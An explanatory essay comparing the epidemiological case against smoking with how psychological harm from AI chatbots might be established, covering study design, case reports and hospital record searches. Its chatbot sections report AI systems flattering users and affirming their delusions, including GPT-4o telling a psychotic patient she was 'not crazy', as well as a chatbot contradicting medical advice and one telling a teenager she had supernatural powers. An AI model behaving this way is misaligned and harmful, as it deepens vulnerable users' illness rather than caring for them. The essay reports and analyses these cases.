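# How the evidence established that smoking causes disease, and whether similar evidence could establish psychological harm from chatbots

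## The two causal claims and how such claims are tested

Cigarette smoking is the largest cause of death before the age of 70 in high-income countries, but doctors in 1930 did not know this. The epidemiologist Prabhat Jha recounts in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020) that lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century, and that when it began killing far more men in the early twentieth, people usually attributed the rise to better diagnosis and car exhaust. Researchers built the case against cigarettes between 1939 and 1964. Most of the evidence came from epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations, and no single study was conclusive.

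Whether AI chatbots cause psychological harm is the same type of question as whether smoking causes disease, though the answer may differ from one harm to the next. Chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT from the American company OpenAI, that reply in ordinary language by predicting likely words from patterns in enormous amounts of text. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, users and their families have reported delusions, suicides and withdrawal from other people after heavy use, and some families have sued. Other users report feeling less lonely. JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, gathers evidence of both harm and benefit in *AI Chatbots* (2026).

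### The tobacco claim

The claim is that smoking raises a person's chance of getting lung cancer and several other diseases above what it would have been if the same person had not smoked. Jha lists emphysema, heart attack, stroke and bladder cancer among the other diseases. Between the ages of 30 and 69, smokers die at about three times the rate of non-smokers who resemble them in drinking, obesity, education and economic status. If smokers died at the non-smokers' rate, about two-thirds of their deaths at those ages would not happen.

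A cause of disease does not have to be sufficient, meaning that everyone exposed falls ill, or necessary, meaning that nobody falls ill without it. Smoking causes lung cancer even though many lifelong smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. Similarly, someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day and stays well does not disprove the claim that chatbots cause psychological harm, and neither do the many people whose psychosis began before chatbots existed.

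The claim that smoking causes disease depends on a comparison that nobody can make directly. Researchers can observe a smoker's health at 60, but not the health that the same person would have had at 60 without cigarettes, which epidemiologists call the counterfactual. In practice, they use a group of non-smokers as a substitute, and most arguments over the claim have been about whether that substitute is fair.

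### Reading a comparison

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers for twenty years and count the lung cancers. The numbers here are invented.

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Non-smokers | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The risk is 1% in smokers and 0.1% in non-smokers, so the relative risk, the first divided by the second, is 10. If the non-smokers are a fair substitute, smoking accounts for an excess of 90 cases among the smokers' 100, although nobody can identify which 90. The excess as a share of smokers' cases is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk. A relative risk of 3 gives two-thirds, which is where Jha's figure comes from, and a relative risk of 1.2 gives one-sixth.

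Many studies cannot measure risk in this way, because they start with patients and look back at their habits. These case-control studies give an odds ratio instead. Among the people with lung cancer in the table, the odds of being a smoker are 100 to 10, or 10. Among the people without it, they are 9,900 to 9,990, or 0.99. The odds ratio is therefore 10.1, very near the relative risk, because lung cancer is rare even in smokers. The two measures differ more when the outcome is common. If 40% of heavy chatbot users and 20% of non-users were lonely, the relative risk would be 2 and the odds ratio about 2.7, so a headline that reported the odds ratio as a relative risk would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

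Chance also affects the estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and for the table it runs from about 5 to 19. With a tenth as many people, and so 10 cases against 1, the estimate would still be 10, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 78. The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of cases, so effects on rare events are hard to estimate precisely. A study with few cases can also find no increase in risk when there is one. If a study put the relative risk of suicide in chatbot users at 1.0, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.5, it would not have shown that chatbots are safe, because it could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

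Adding participants to a study does not remove confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on depression, but that 20% of lonely people become depressed within a year, compared with 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that 60% of heavy chatbot users are lonely, compared with 20% of non-users. Then 14% of heavy users and 8% of non-users would become depressed, a relative risk of 1.75 due entirely to loneliness. The difference would disappear if researchers compared lonely users with lonely non-users, but they could do this only if they had measured loneliness at the start.

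When loneliness is the outcome, the same fact creates a different problem, reverse causation, in which the outcome or its early stages lead to the exposure. There is good reason to expect this with chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of students using a companion chatbot in which 90% were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations. Those figures are as consistent with lonely students seeking company as with the chatbot making students lonely. Distress also seems to lead people to use chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

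Latency is the time between exposure and the outcome appearing, and for smoking and lung cancer it lasts decades. Americans smoked an average of 1 cigarette a day in 1910, 4 in 1930 and 10 in 1950, by Jha's figures, but lung cancer death rates in American men did not peak until after 1990. Heart disease appears sooner. A study that ends before the latency period is over will find little and may mislead. For example, an early American study of a million people found no marked rise in risk among women, most of whom had not started smoking in early adolescence.

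In a dose-response relationship, the outcome changes with the amount of exposure. This strengthens a causal case because a confounder would have to vary in step with the dose to produce the same pattern. But "amount" can mean several things, even for cigarettes. A person who smokes a pack a day from age 15 to 45 and one who smokes two packs a day from 30 to 45 smoke the same number of cigarettes, but the first has a far higher risk of lung cancer.

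### The chatbot claims

"Chatbots harm mental health" is too vague to test because it covers at least eight different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The timings in the table are expectations, because few studies have run long enough to measure them.

| Outcome | When an effect would probably appear | Frequency and severity |
|---|---|---|
| First onset of delusions | Weeks to months of intensive use | Rare, severe |
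| Worsening of existing delusions | Days to months | Rare in the population, severe |
| Suicidal acts | From a single conversation to months | Rare, sometimes fatal |
| Depression | Months to a year or more | Common, mostly mild or moderate |
| Loneliness | Weeks to months, in either direction | Common, mostly mild |
| Dependence | Months | Perhaps common when mild, rare when severe |
| Loss of social contact | Months to years | Perhaps common, mild at first |
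| Loss of social skill | Years, above all in people who grow up with chatbots | Unknown |

Onset and worsening of delusions need separate rows because the popular label "AI psychosis" covers both, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes. The paper also gives the label's unproven causal claim as one reason to be cautious about it. Worsening is easier to believe, since it requires only that a chatbot aggravate an existing illness. It is not known whether a chatbot can start a lasting psychosis in someone without marked risk factors. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) offers a reason to doubt it: so many people now use chatbots that, if they could do this, clinics might be expected to see far more cases. That is a fair argument against a large effect on all users, but a much weaker one against a small effect or one limited to the heaviest users.

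The best hints about how quickly harm appears come from people who believe that chatbot use harmed them or a relative. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 such reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 reports that gave one, and the median duration of symptoms was 4 months in the 84 that gave one. The people who chose to write in may be unusual, and length of use is not the same as time to first symptom. Still, the figures suggest that delusions take months to develop, which would make them far quicker to study than lung cancer.

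Counts of users in crisis are much larger. OpenAI released estimates the same week it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The share with heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also 0.15%, according to Dataconomy. None of these figures measures harm done by chatbots, because they have no comparison group and a product with hundreds of millions of users will include many people who were already ill or suicidal. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*,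 compare relying on such company data to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

Depression and loneliness are common enough to study in ordinary samples, but the length of follow-up could change the result. JCOTS describes small studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety over days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained to provide treatment, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. A four-week experiment that finds a benefit and a two-year study that finds harm could both be right.

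Dependence can look like enthusiasm until something interrupts the chatbot use. JCOTS lists among its signs grief and distress when an update changes a character the user has grown attached to. Loss of social contact is slower and harder to notice. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented personas, twice, an average of 12 months apart. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, but the analysis used measures of both from that survey, so it cannot show which came first. Loss of social skill would take longer still, and following adults for a year would probably miss it in teenagers.

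### Cigarettes and chatbots as exposures

Cigarettes are much alike and smokers can count them, so Jha can estimate that there is roughly one death per million cigarettes in the United States and Canada. Cigarettes were never completely uniform, though. From about 1930, changes in American manufacturing and better cultivation and processing of tobacco made smoke easier to inhale, and cancers shifted from the upper airways towards the lungs. Manufacturers later added filters with small holes to dilute the smoke, but smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers. Still, these changes happened over decades, and the smoke did not adapt to the person inhaling it.

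Chatbots differ by product. In a study that JCOTS cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots, which companies market for friendship or romance, did so 22.2% of the time. Products also change while keeping the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI also introduced memory across conversations that month. Anyone using ChatGPT that spring was therefore exposed to something new without having chosen it.

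Parikh and colleagues point out that a chatbot adapts to each person, so two people with identical hours of use receive different treatments. A relative risk for "chatbot use" would average over people drafting invoices and people discussing suicide. They propose recording people's access to AI, which systems they use, how intensively, for what purpose and how much they rely on them. No amount of smoking improves the lungs, but Parikh and colleagues warn that moderate chatbot use might help and extreme use harm. A study looking for a steady rise in harm with dose could then miss both effects.

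OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, one additional suicide a year per 100,000 users would mean 12,000 additional deaths a year, but a study following 10,000 users for a year would most likely record none of them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily.

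Far fewer use them for comfort, though how many depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of all adults in that survey used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The share using them for emotional support was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Only half of adults use chatbots, so 10% of adults is about a fifth of users, close to the 25% of American users in a survey cited by *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). In Britain the share was 31% of regular users in December 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), but that question also covered help with decisions. Almost one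 in five adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice, according to Gotkine's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026).

Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller number. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional in nature, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Many of these conversations probably started as something else. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that people often come to use chatbots for emotional support by accident, in the middle of a practical task. A study that recruited only from companion apps would miss these people.

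### Tobacco milestones

ChatGPT has been public for four years. The tobacco evidence took 25 years to get from the first case-control study to an official American verdict, and by 1939 cigarettes had been spreading for decades. The main dates come from Jha and, for the British doctors, from *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025):

- **1939:** a German study compares the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people free of cancer.
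- **1943:** a second German study uses the same method and again finds that most of the patients smoked.
- **1950:** Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, publish case-control studies linking smoking to lung cancer.
- **1956:** Doll and Hill report on deaths among some 40,000 British doctors whose smoking they had recorded beforehand.
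- **1959:** Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn have by now set up a study of a million American men and women.
- **1962:** the Royal College of Physicians in London documents a strong association between smoking and lung cancer.
- **1964:** the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

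## First signals from case reports and population trends

Doctors saw lung cancer increasing decades before anyone compared the smoking habits of patients and other people. In the nineteenth century the disease was so rare that they attributed most cases to substances such as arsenic, coal tar and asbestos. Historians often credit Isaac Adler with first formally suggesting a link to cigarettes, in 1912, according to *Maintaining momentum*, a 2026 history of the disease in the United States. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill noted that recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. A larger and older population explained little of this increase. The age-adjusted death rate rose from 1.1 per 100,000 in 1901–20 to 10.6 in 1936–39 in men, and from 0.7 to 2.5 in women.

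### Better diagnosis

Many doctors thought the increase was an illusion. Methods of examining the lungs had improved greatly since the 1920s, so doctors might simply have been finding cancers they used to miss. Kennaway and Kennaway (1947), in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*, tested this idea with 38,418 men's death certificates from 1921 to 1938. They compared lung cancer with cancer of the larynx, or voice box, which belongs to the same airway but is easy to inspect. Between 1921–32 and 1933–38, average deaths from cancer of the larynx rose from 789 a year to 900, while deaths from lung cancer rose from 734 a year to 2,457. An ageing population, or a new readiness to write "cancer" on certificates, would have raised both. The comparison could not rule out better diagnosis of the lungs, because that would have raised only the lung cancer figure.

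Lung cancer officially killed 361 men in 1921 and 5,982 in 1945. If the true number had hardly changed, more than 5,600 men must have died of lung cancer in 1921 with some other disease on the certificate. Tumours in the space between the lungs caused too few deaths to account for these, and so did lung abscesses, at about 100 deaths a year. But tuberculosis and pneumonia killed so many people that a few thousand misdiagnosed cancers could have gone unnoticed among them. Two other findings suggested that better diagnosis was not the whole explanation. The share of lung cancer deaths with an autopsy stayed at about 25%, and doctors, who had the best access to diagnosis, died of lung cancer only about 25% more often than other men of their age.

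The statistician Percy Stocks found a better way to separate a real increase from an apparent one. A new diagnostic method reaches patients of all ages at about the same time, so it should raise the recorded lung cancer rate in every generation in the same years, whereas a new habit that people take up when young should raise it mainly in later generations. In *Studies of Cancer death rates at Different Ages in England and Wales*, Stocks (1953) grouped men by when they were born and followed each group as it aged. He divided their lung cancer deaths by their deaths from all other cancers to remove the rise with age that most cancers share.

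He found both patterns. Between 1927 and 1937 the ratio rose at every age, soon after a 1926 paper had made the disease easier to recognise, and Stocks thought better diagnosis was the most probable reason. From 1937 to 1946 it rose by about 7% a year in men born since 1890, more slowly in men born between 1875 and 1890, and hardly at all in older men. Better diagnosis does not easily explain this difference between generations, so the sceptics were probably wrong about the later increase, though right about much of the early one.

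### Road tar, car exhaust and influenza

Doll and Hill named two main explanations for a real increase in lung cancer: tobacco, and air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads, gas-works, factories and coal fires. *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial in the same issue of the British Medical Journal as their paper, added respiratory infections and certain occupations.

Kennaway and Kennaway looked at the men most exposed to road tar and found little evidence that it explained the rise in lung cancer. Street cleaners, paving workers and drivers had slightly more lung cancer than average, but the paving workers' rate had fallen relative to that of other men. Together, these occupations accounted for 391 of the 8,749 additional deaths between 1927–32 and 1933–38. Household fires also released far more tar than roads did. Workers exposed to coal gas and tar had at most two and a half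 times the usual rate, and there were too few of them to affect the national figures.

Coal smoke better explained where lung cancer was common. In the 1920s, men aged 55 to 59 in London died of lung cancer at four times the rate of men the same age in rural districts. Better diagnosis in city hospitals might have explained the difference, but so might something in town air. But coal smoke was probably decreasing while lung cancer multiplied, because homes were replacing coal with gas and electricity.

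Car exhaust was harder to dismiss, because traffic had grown over the same decades as cigarette smoking. In 1953 Stocks knew of no firm evidence for or against it, and he kept vehicles on his list of likely causes, along with cigarettes and household smoke. A later analysis, *The Incidence of Cancer of the Lung 1932-1956*, inferred that some cause of lung cancer had increased almost explosively early in the century. The first possibility it considered was motor traffic.

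The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 had damaged millions of lungs, and a delay of ten to twenty years would put the resulting cancers at about the time lung cancer increased. But none of the later epidemics Stocks examined killed more than a seventh as many people. So if influenza had caused the increase, lung cancer should have peaked and then fallen a long way, and it never did. Stocks still could not exclude influenza as a contributing factor.

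He put an upper limit on how much new drugs could have contributed to the rise in lung cancer deaths. Sulphonamides, and later penicillin, kept alive some men who would once have died of pneumonia before anyone found their tumour. Yearly pneumonia deaths among men aged 34 to 68 fell by 1,930 between 1939 and 1949, while lung cancer deaths among men a year older rose by 4,942 between 1940 and 1950. Even if every man saved from pneumonia had died of lung cancer a year later, about 3,000 of the additional deaths would remain unexplained.

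### Cigarette sales and radio licences

Kennaway and Kennaway reported that tobacco consumption in the United Kingdom rose from 128 million pounds in 1924 to 250 million in 1946, and that the share smoked as cigarettes rose from 56% to over 80%. They explicitly declined to treat this as proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They pointed out that the number of radio licences had increased about tenfold in twenty years, on a curve very like that for lung cancer. Cigarette consumption had less than tripled, so its rise matched that of lung cancer less closely.

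Any two things that grow steadily over the same decades will be strongly correlated, so twenty yearly figures for each add little to the single observation that both went up. Latency makes the problem worse. If cancer appears decades after people start smoking, deaths in 1945 should be compared with cigarette consumption around 1920, and a researcher who is free to choose the delay can make many pairs of curves match. Some writers used the trends to argue against smoking as a cause, because lung cancer had increased more in men while smoking had increased more in women. A long delay would explain this difference, since women took up cigarettes later, but the trends could not establish how long the delay was.

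Iceland offered a more useful comparison. In 1,939 autopsies between 1932 and 1948, pathologists in Reykjavik found only 12 cancers that had started in the lung. Icelanders had come late to cigarettes, and tobacco consumption reached a pound per person in 1945, a level Britain had passed by 1920. The British Medical Journal's editorial asked whether lung cancer would increase there over the next twenty years. This at least gave the tobacco theory a test it could fail, which a match between past curves did not. But Iceland also differed from Britain in traffic, industry and much else.

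Individual cases were no more helpful than population trends in showing whether smoking caused lung cancer. In 1950, 80% of British men smoked, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). A doctor with ten male lung cancer patients would therefore expect eight of them to be smokers even if smoking were harmless.

The trends did lead to better research. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, writes that Kennaway's correlations had little influence because doctors did not yet accept such statistics as an explanation of disease. But Kinlen credits Kennaway and Stocks with overcoming the common view that the rise was only a matter of diagnosis. In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council agreed to a large study of patients' past smoking, which Doll and Hill carried out.

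### A patient who relapsed

Chatbot research, by contrast, has started with individual patients, and population figures barely cover the years in which people have used chatbots. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed accounts from a hospital, describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but not of psychosis or mania.

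After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using OpenAI's GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about him. It warned that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces of his life online and described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging technology. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

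She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, the delusions returned and she needed a second, shorter hospital stay.

A relapse of this kind looks like strong evidence. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a side effect often stop it and see whether the symptom goes away. If it does, and comes back when the patient takes the drug again, the case against the drug is much stronger, because coincidence is unlikely to produce the whole sequence. Each patient is also compared only with himself or herself, so genes, upbringing and medical history stay the same. The test requires a symptom that appears quickly and is reversible, so it was no use for lung cancer, where the tumour remains after the smoker quits. It suits delusions much better, because they can appear quickly and go away.

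The test also requires that nothing else changes at the same time, and in this case almost everything did.

| | First episode | Recovery | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, overnight | Use interrupted | Use resumed, now with GPT-5 |
| Stimulant for ADHD | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Reduced | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
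| Sleep | Very little | Sleeping medication as needed | Little, because of air travel |

Stimulants can cause psychosis, severe sleep loss can bring on delusions or mania, and stopping an antipsychotic is a common reason for relapse. Her doctors were also still considering bipolar disorder, in which an antidepressant can trigger mania. The pattern would look the same if the chatbot had had no effect. Her relapse with GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", would also be somewhat surprising if the first model's readiness to agree had been the main cause.

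Sleep loss could be an alternative explanation for the psychosis or one of the ways a chatbot contributes to it. The patient was already short of sleep from work when she opened ChatGPT, and she lost another night's sleep talking to it. Sleeplessness can also be an early symptom of mania. If chatbots cause psychosis by keeping people awake, a researcher who adjusted for sleep would underestimate the harm.

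Other case reports have similar problems. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose doctors thought drugs had set off the episode. The chatbot backed his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But when her parents brought her to hospital, she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept for a week, which could point to a physical illness.

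A case would be more informative if the patient relapsed after going back to a chatbot while sleeping normally and taking the same medication as before. No doctor could ethically arrange that, but patients sometimes do it on their own. A company can also end many people's exposure at once without changing their prescriptions, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o.

A confounded case can still be worth publishing if it records the order of events. The conversation logs in Pierre and colleagues' report do this, whereas a smoker's memory of the past thirty years does not. The logs show that the patient came to the chatbot with the idea that her brother had left something for her to find, and that the chatbot then encouraged it. This sequence fits the explanation that the chatbot worsened a developing delusion better than the explanation that it created one from nothing.

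### Hospital records and news reports

Researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. They found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of them. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

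The counts of 38 and 32 do not measure the balance of harm and benefit, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and had more reason to write down a delusion about ChatGPT than a pleasant conversation with it. Notes suggesting harm became more frequent over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, the study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also expects that many cases went undetected. Both are quite likely true. A similar question arose about lung cancer, when people argued over whether the disease was increasing or doctors were getting better at finding it.

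A larger American search began after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 73 with both a diagnosis of psychosis and a relevant mention of AI. Chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, and the researchers called these cases AI psychosis. In another 17 the use was neutral, such as looking for recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot.

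Those last 28 patients matter for the case reports because people with psychosis have long worked the technology around them into their delusions. The content of a delusion is therefore weak evidence about its cause, even when the delusion is about ChatGPT.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. This may be because people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, or because doctors ask new patients more questions. It does not mean that chatbots caused the 17 first episodes. The researchers rated only 3 of the 28 cases as new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and 18 as existing symptoms that the chatbot amplified. They relied only on the treating staff's notes, and the rating system has not been clinically validated.

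The timing is also only suggestive. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 interactions appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the study, so if the interactions had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen within it. Either growth in chatbot use or growth in doctors' interest could easily account for the other 8.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. That figure does not compare well with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although Bergson and colleagues suggest that the two converge. The Vanderbilt figure counts patients whose doctors wrote something down over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users whose messages it flagged in a single week. OpenAI's percentage is also about five times as high.

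News coverage is even more selective. Chung, Bernier and Hudon, in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed 71 articles from September 2025 to January 2026, which covered 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) reported a suicide. That is a share of articles, not of people, so a death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times. Lawsuits drew much of the coverage, and someone who recovers at home is unlikely to sue or make the news.

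The articles also left out most of what a doctor would want to know. More than half gave no definite information about the person's earlier mental health. Only 4 of the 71 mentioned any other explanation, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records. Their most common evidence was chat logs or screenshots, which can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply but not what the person would have done without the chatbot.

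### How many cases coincidence would produce

Case reports and record searches supply only one of the four numbers needed to calculate a relative risk, the number of people who used a chatbot and became ill. Doctors can sometimes identify a cause without the other three. The British Medical Journal's editorial noted that medicine accepted betel-nut chewing as a cause of mouth cancer although nobody could calculate the rate accurately. Such reasoning works best when the disease is very rare in people without the exposure, and psychosis is more common than that among people who don't use chatbots.

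Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. This is an assumption, and probably a low one. University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* describes a study that found 152,587 new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among about 12 million people in Ontario, Canada, between 1993 and 2023. That works out at 40 or so per 100,000 a year, though it covers a broad range of disorders. If chatbots had no effect at all, and OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users were like everyone else, then

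1,200,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 300,000

of them would have a first episode every year, or more than 800 a day.

Many would have been using ChatGPT shortly beforehand simply because they use it every week. Suppose 1% of users, or 12 million people, talk to it for hours a day. Even if it had no effect on their risk, about 3,000 of them would become psychotic each year, and their families would find thousands of messages on their phones. If heavy use doubled the risk, about 6,000 would. Chung and colleagues' 36 cases, or the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues collected, could have occurred whether or not heavy use raises the risk. They are far too few to show that chatbots cause psychosis, but the small number isn't reassuring either, because most cases never reach a journalist or a researcher.

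### What population rates could reveal

If chatbots cause a lot of illness, national rates should eventually rise, as lung cancer rates did. How much depends on the relative risk, RR, and on the exposed share of the population, *p*. Compared with a population in which nobody is exposed, the rate of disease is

1 + *p* × (RR − 1)

times as high. If 80% of men smoke and smoking multiplies the risk by 10, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 9, or 8.2. Lung cancer would become 8.2 times as common, which is not far from the roughly tenfold rise in men's recorded death rate between the start of the century and the late 1930s. No statistician could miss an increase of that size, even if many argued about its cause.

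Now suppose that 5% of people are heavy chatbot users and that heavy use doubles the risk of psychosis. The national rate would be 1 + 0.05 × 1, or 1.05, times what it would otherwise be, a rise of 5%. The doubled risk would be serious for those users, but the national rate would hardly change. The same arithmetic applies to suicide or any other outcome. National rates could still rule out a much larger effect. If heavy use multiplied the risk by 10, as smoking does in the first example, the national rate would rise by 45%, and psychiatric services would notice.

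The Ontario study shows how easily other changes could hide a rise of 5%. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) reports that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 increased by 60% between 1997 and 2023, while the rate was stable or falling at ages 21 to 50. That increase averages about 1.8% a year, so less than three years of the existing trend would add as much as the chatbots in the example.

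Chatbots cannot have caused most of that increase. It began with people born in the 1980s, according to the University of Ottawa, and the data end 13 months after ChatGPT's release. But teenagers' chatbot use has grown quickly since then, and if psychosis diagnoses keep rising at the old rate, the correlation will look as convincing as the one between lung cancer and cigarettes, or between lung cancer and radio licences. To implicate chatbots, researchers would need to show that diagnoses began rising faster after 2022, and that this was not because psychiatrists had become more willing to diagnose psychosis.

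## Comparing people who are ill with people who are not

A case-control study can show whether the people who fell ill were the same people who smoked or used chatbots, which national rates cannot. Researchers define the disease and find people who have it, the cases. They choose controls, people without the disease who would have counted as cases if they had fallen ill. They then find out how much each person smoked, or used a chatbot, before the illness began, and calculate the odds ratio.

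Starting with people who are already ill saves a great deal of work when a disease is rare. Doll and Hill collected 649 men with lung cancer in about 18 months. At the male death rate from lung cancer in the late 1930s, they would have had to follow about 4 million men for that long to see as many deaths. But researchers choose the comparison group themselves and learn about people's habits only after some of them are ill. Most criticism of the tobacco studies concerned these two steps.

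### From Cologne to St Louis

F. H. Müller published the first of the German studies in 1939. He sent questionnaires to the relatives of 86 men who had died of lung cancer in Cologne, and found that only 3 had been non-smokers, against 14 of 86 healthy men of similar age. That gives an odds ratio of about 5. Schairer and Schöniger did much the same in Jena in 1943 and got a similar result, with non-smokers making up 3% of the dead men and 16% of the controls. But they had usable answers from only 93 of the 195 families they wrote to, and from 270 of 700 men in the city. If smokers and non-smokers differed in their willingness to reply, the result could be far too high or far too low.

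Ernst Wynder was a medical student when he began interviewing patients in New York in 1948. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that Wynder got the idea from the autopsy of a man with lung cancer, whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. Evarts Graham, a prominent surgeon in St Louis and a heavy smoker, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer but let Wynder question his patients and introduced him to surgeons elsewhere.

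Wynder and Graham studied 684 patients with lung cancer. Interviewers questioned 634 of them in person about 20 years of smoking, and about their jobs, alcohol use and exposure to dust and fumes. The main comparison covered 605 men and excluded those with adenocarcinoma, a type of tumour that showed no link with smoking in the few patients who had it. Only 1.3% of the 605 were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of male patients without lung cancer, after adjustment for age. Just over half smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the other patients. Thun puts the relative risk at nearly 7, but the percentages of non-smokers give an odds ratio of about 13.

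Wynder and Graham also tested whether their interviewers had influenced the answers. Interviewers who did not know the diagnoses questioned 100 men with lung cancer and 186 with other chest diseases, and doctors outside the team surveyed another 83 patients with lung cancer. Both checks gave similar results. Wynder and Graham were still cautious, concluding that "excessive and prolonged" use of tobacco "seems to be an important factor" in causing lung cancer (quoted in *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*).

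### The London hospitals

Doll and Hill asked 20 London hospitals to notify them of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or large bowel. Four hospital social workers interviewed the patients. For each one with lung cancer, they also interviewed a patient of the same sex and age group who was in the same hospital at about the same time and did not have cancer. They counted as a smoker anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The results for men were:

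| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Other diseases | 622 | 27 | 649 |

The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or 323.5, among the men with lung cancer, and 622 to 27, or 23.0, among the others. The odds ratio is 323.5 / 23.0, or about 14.

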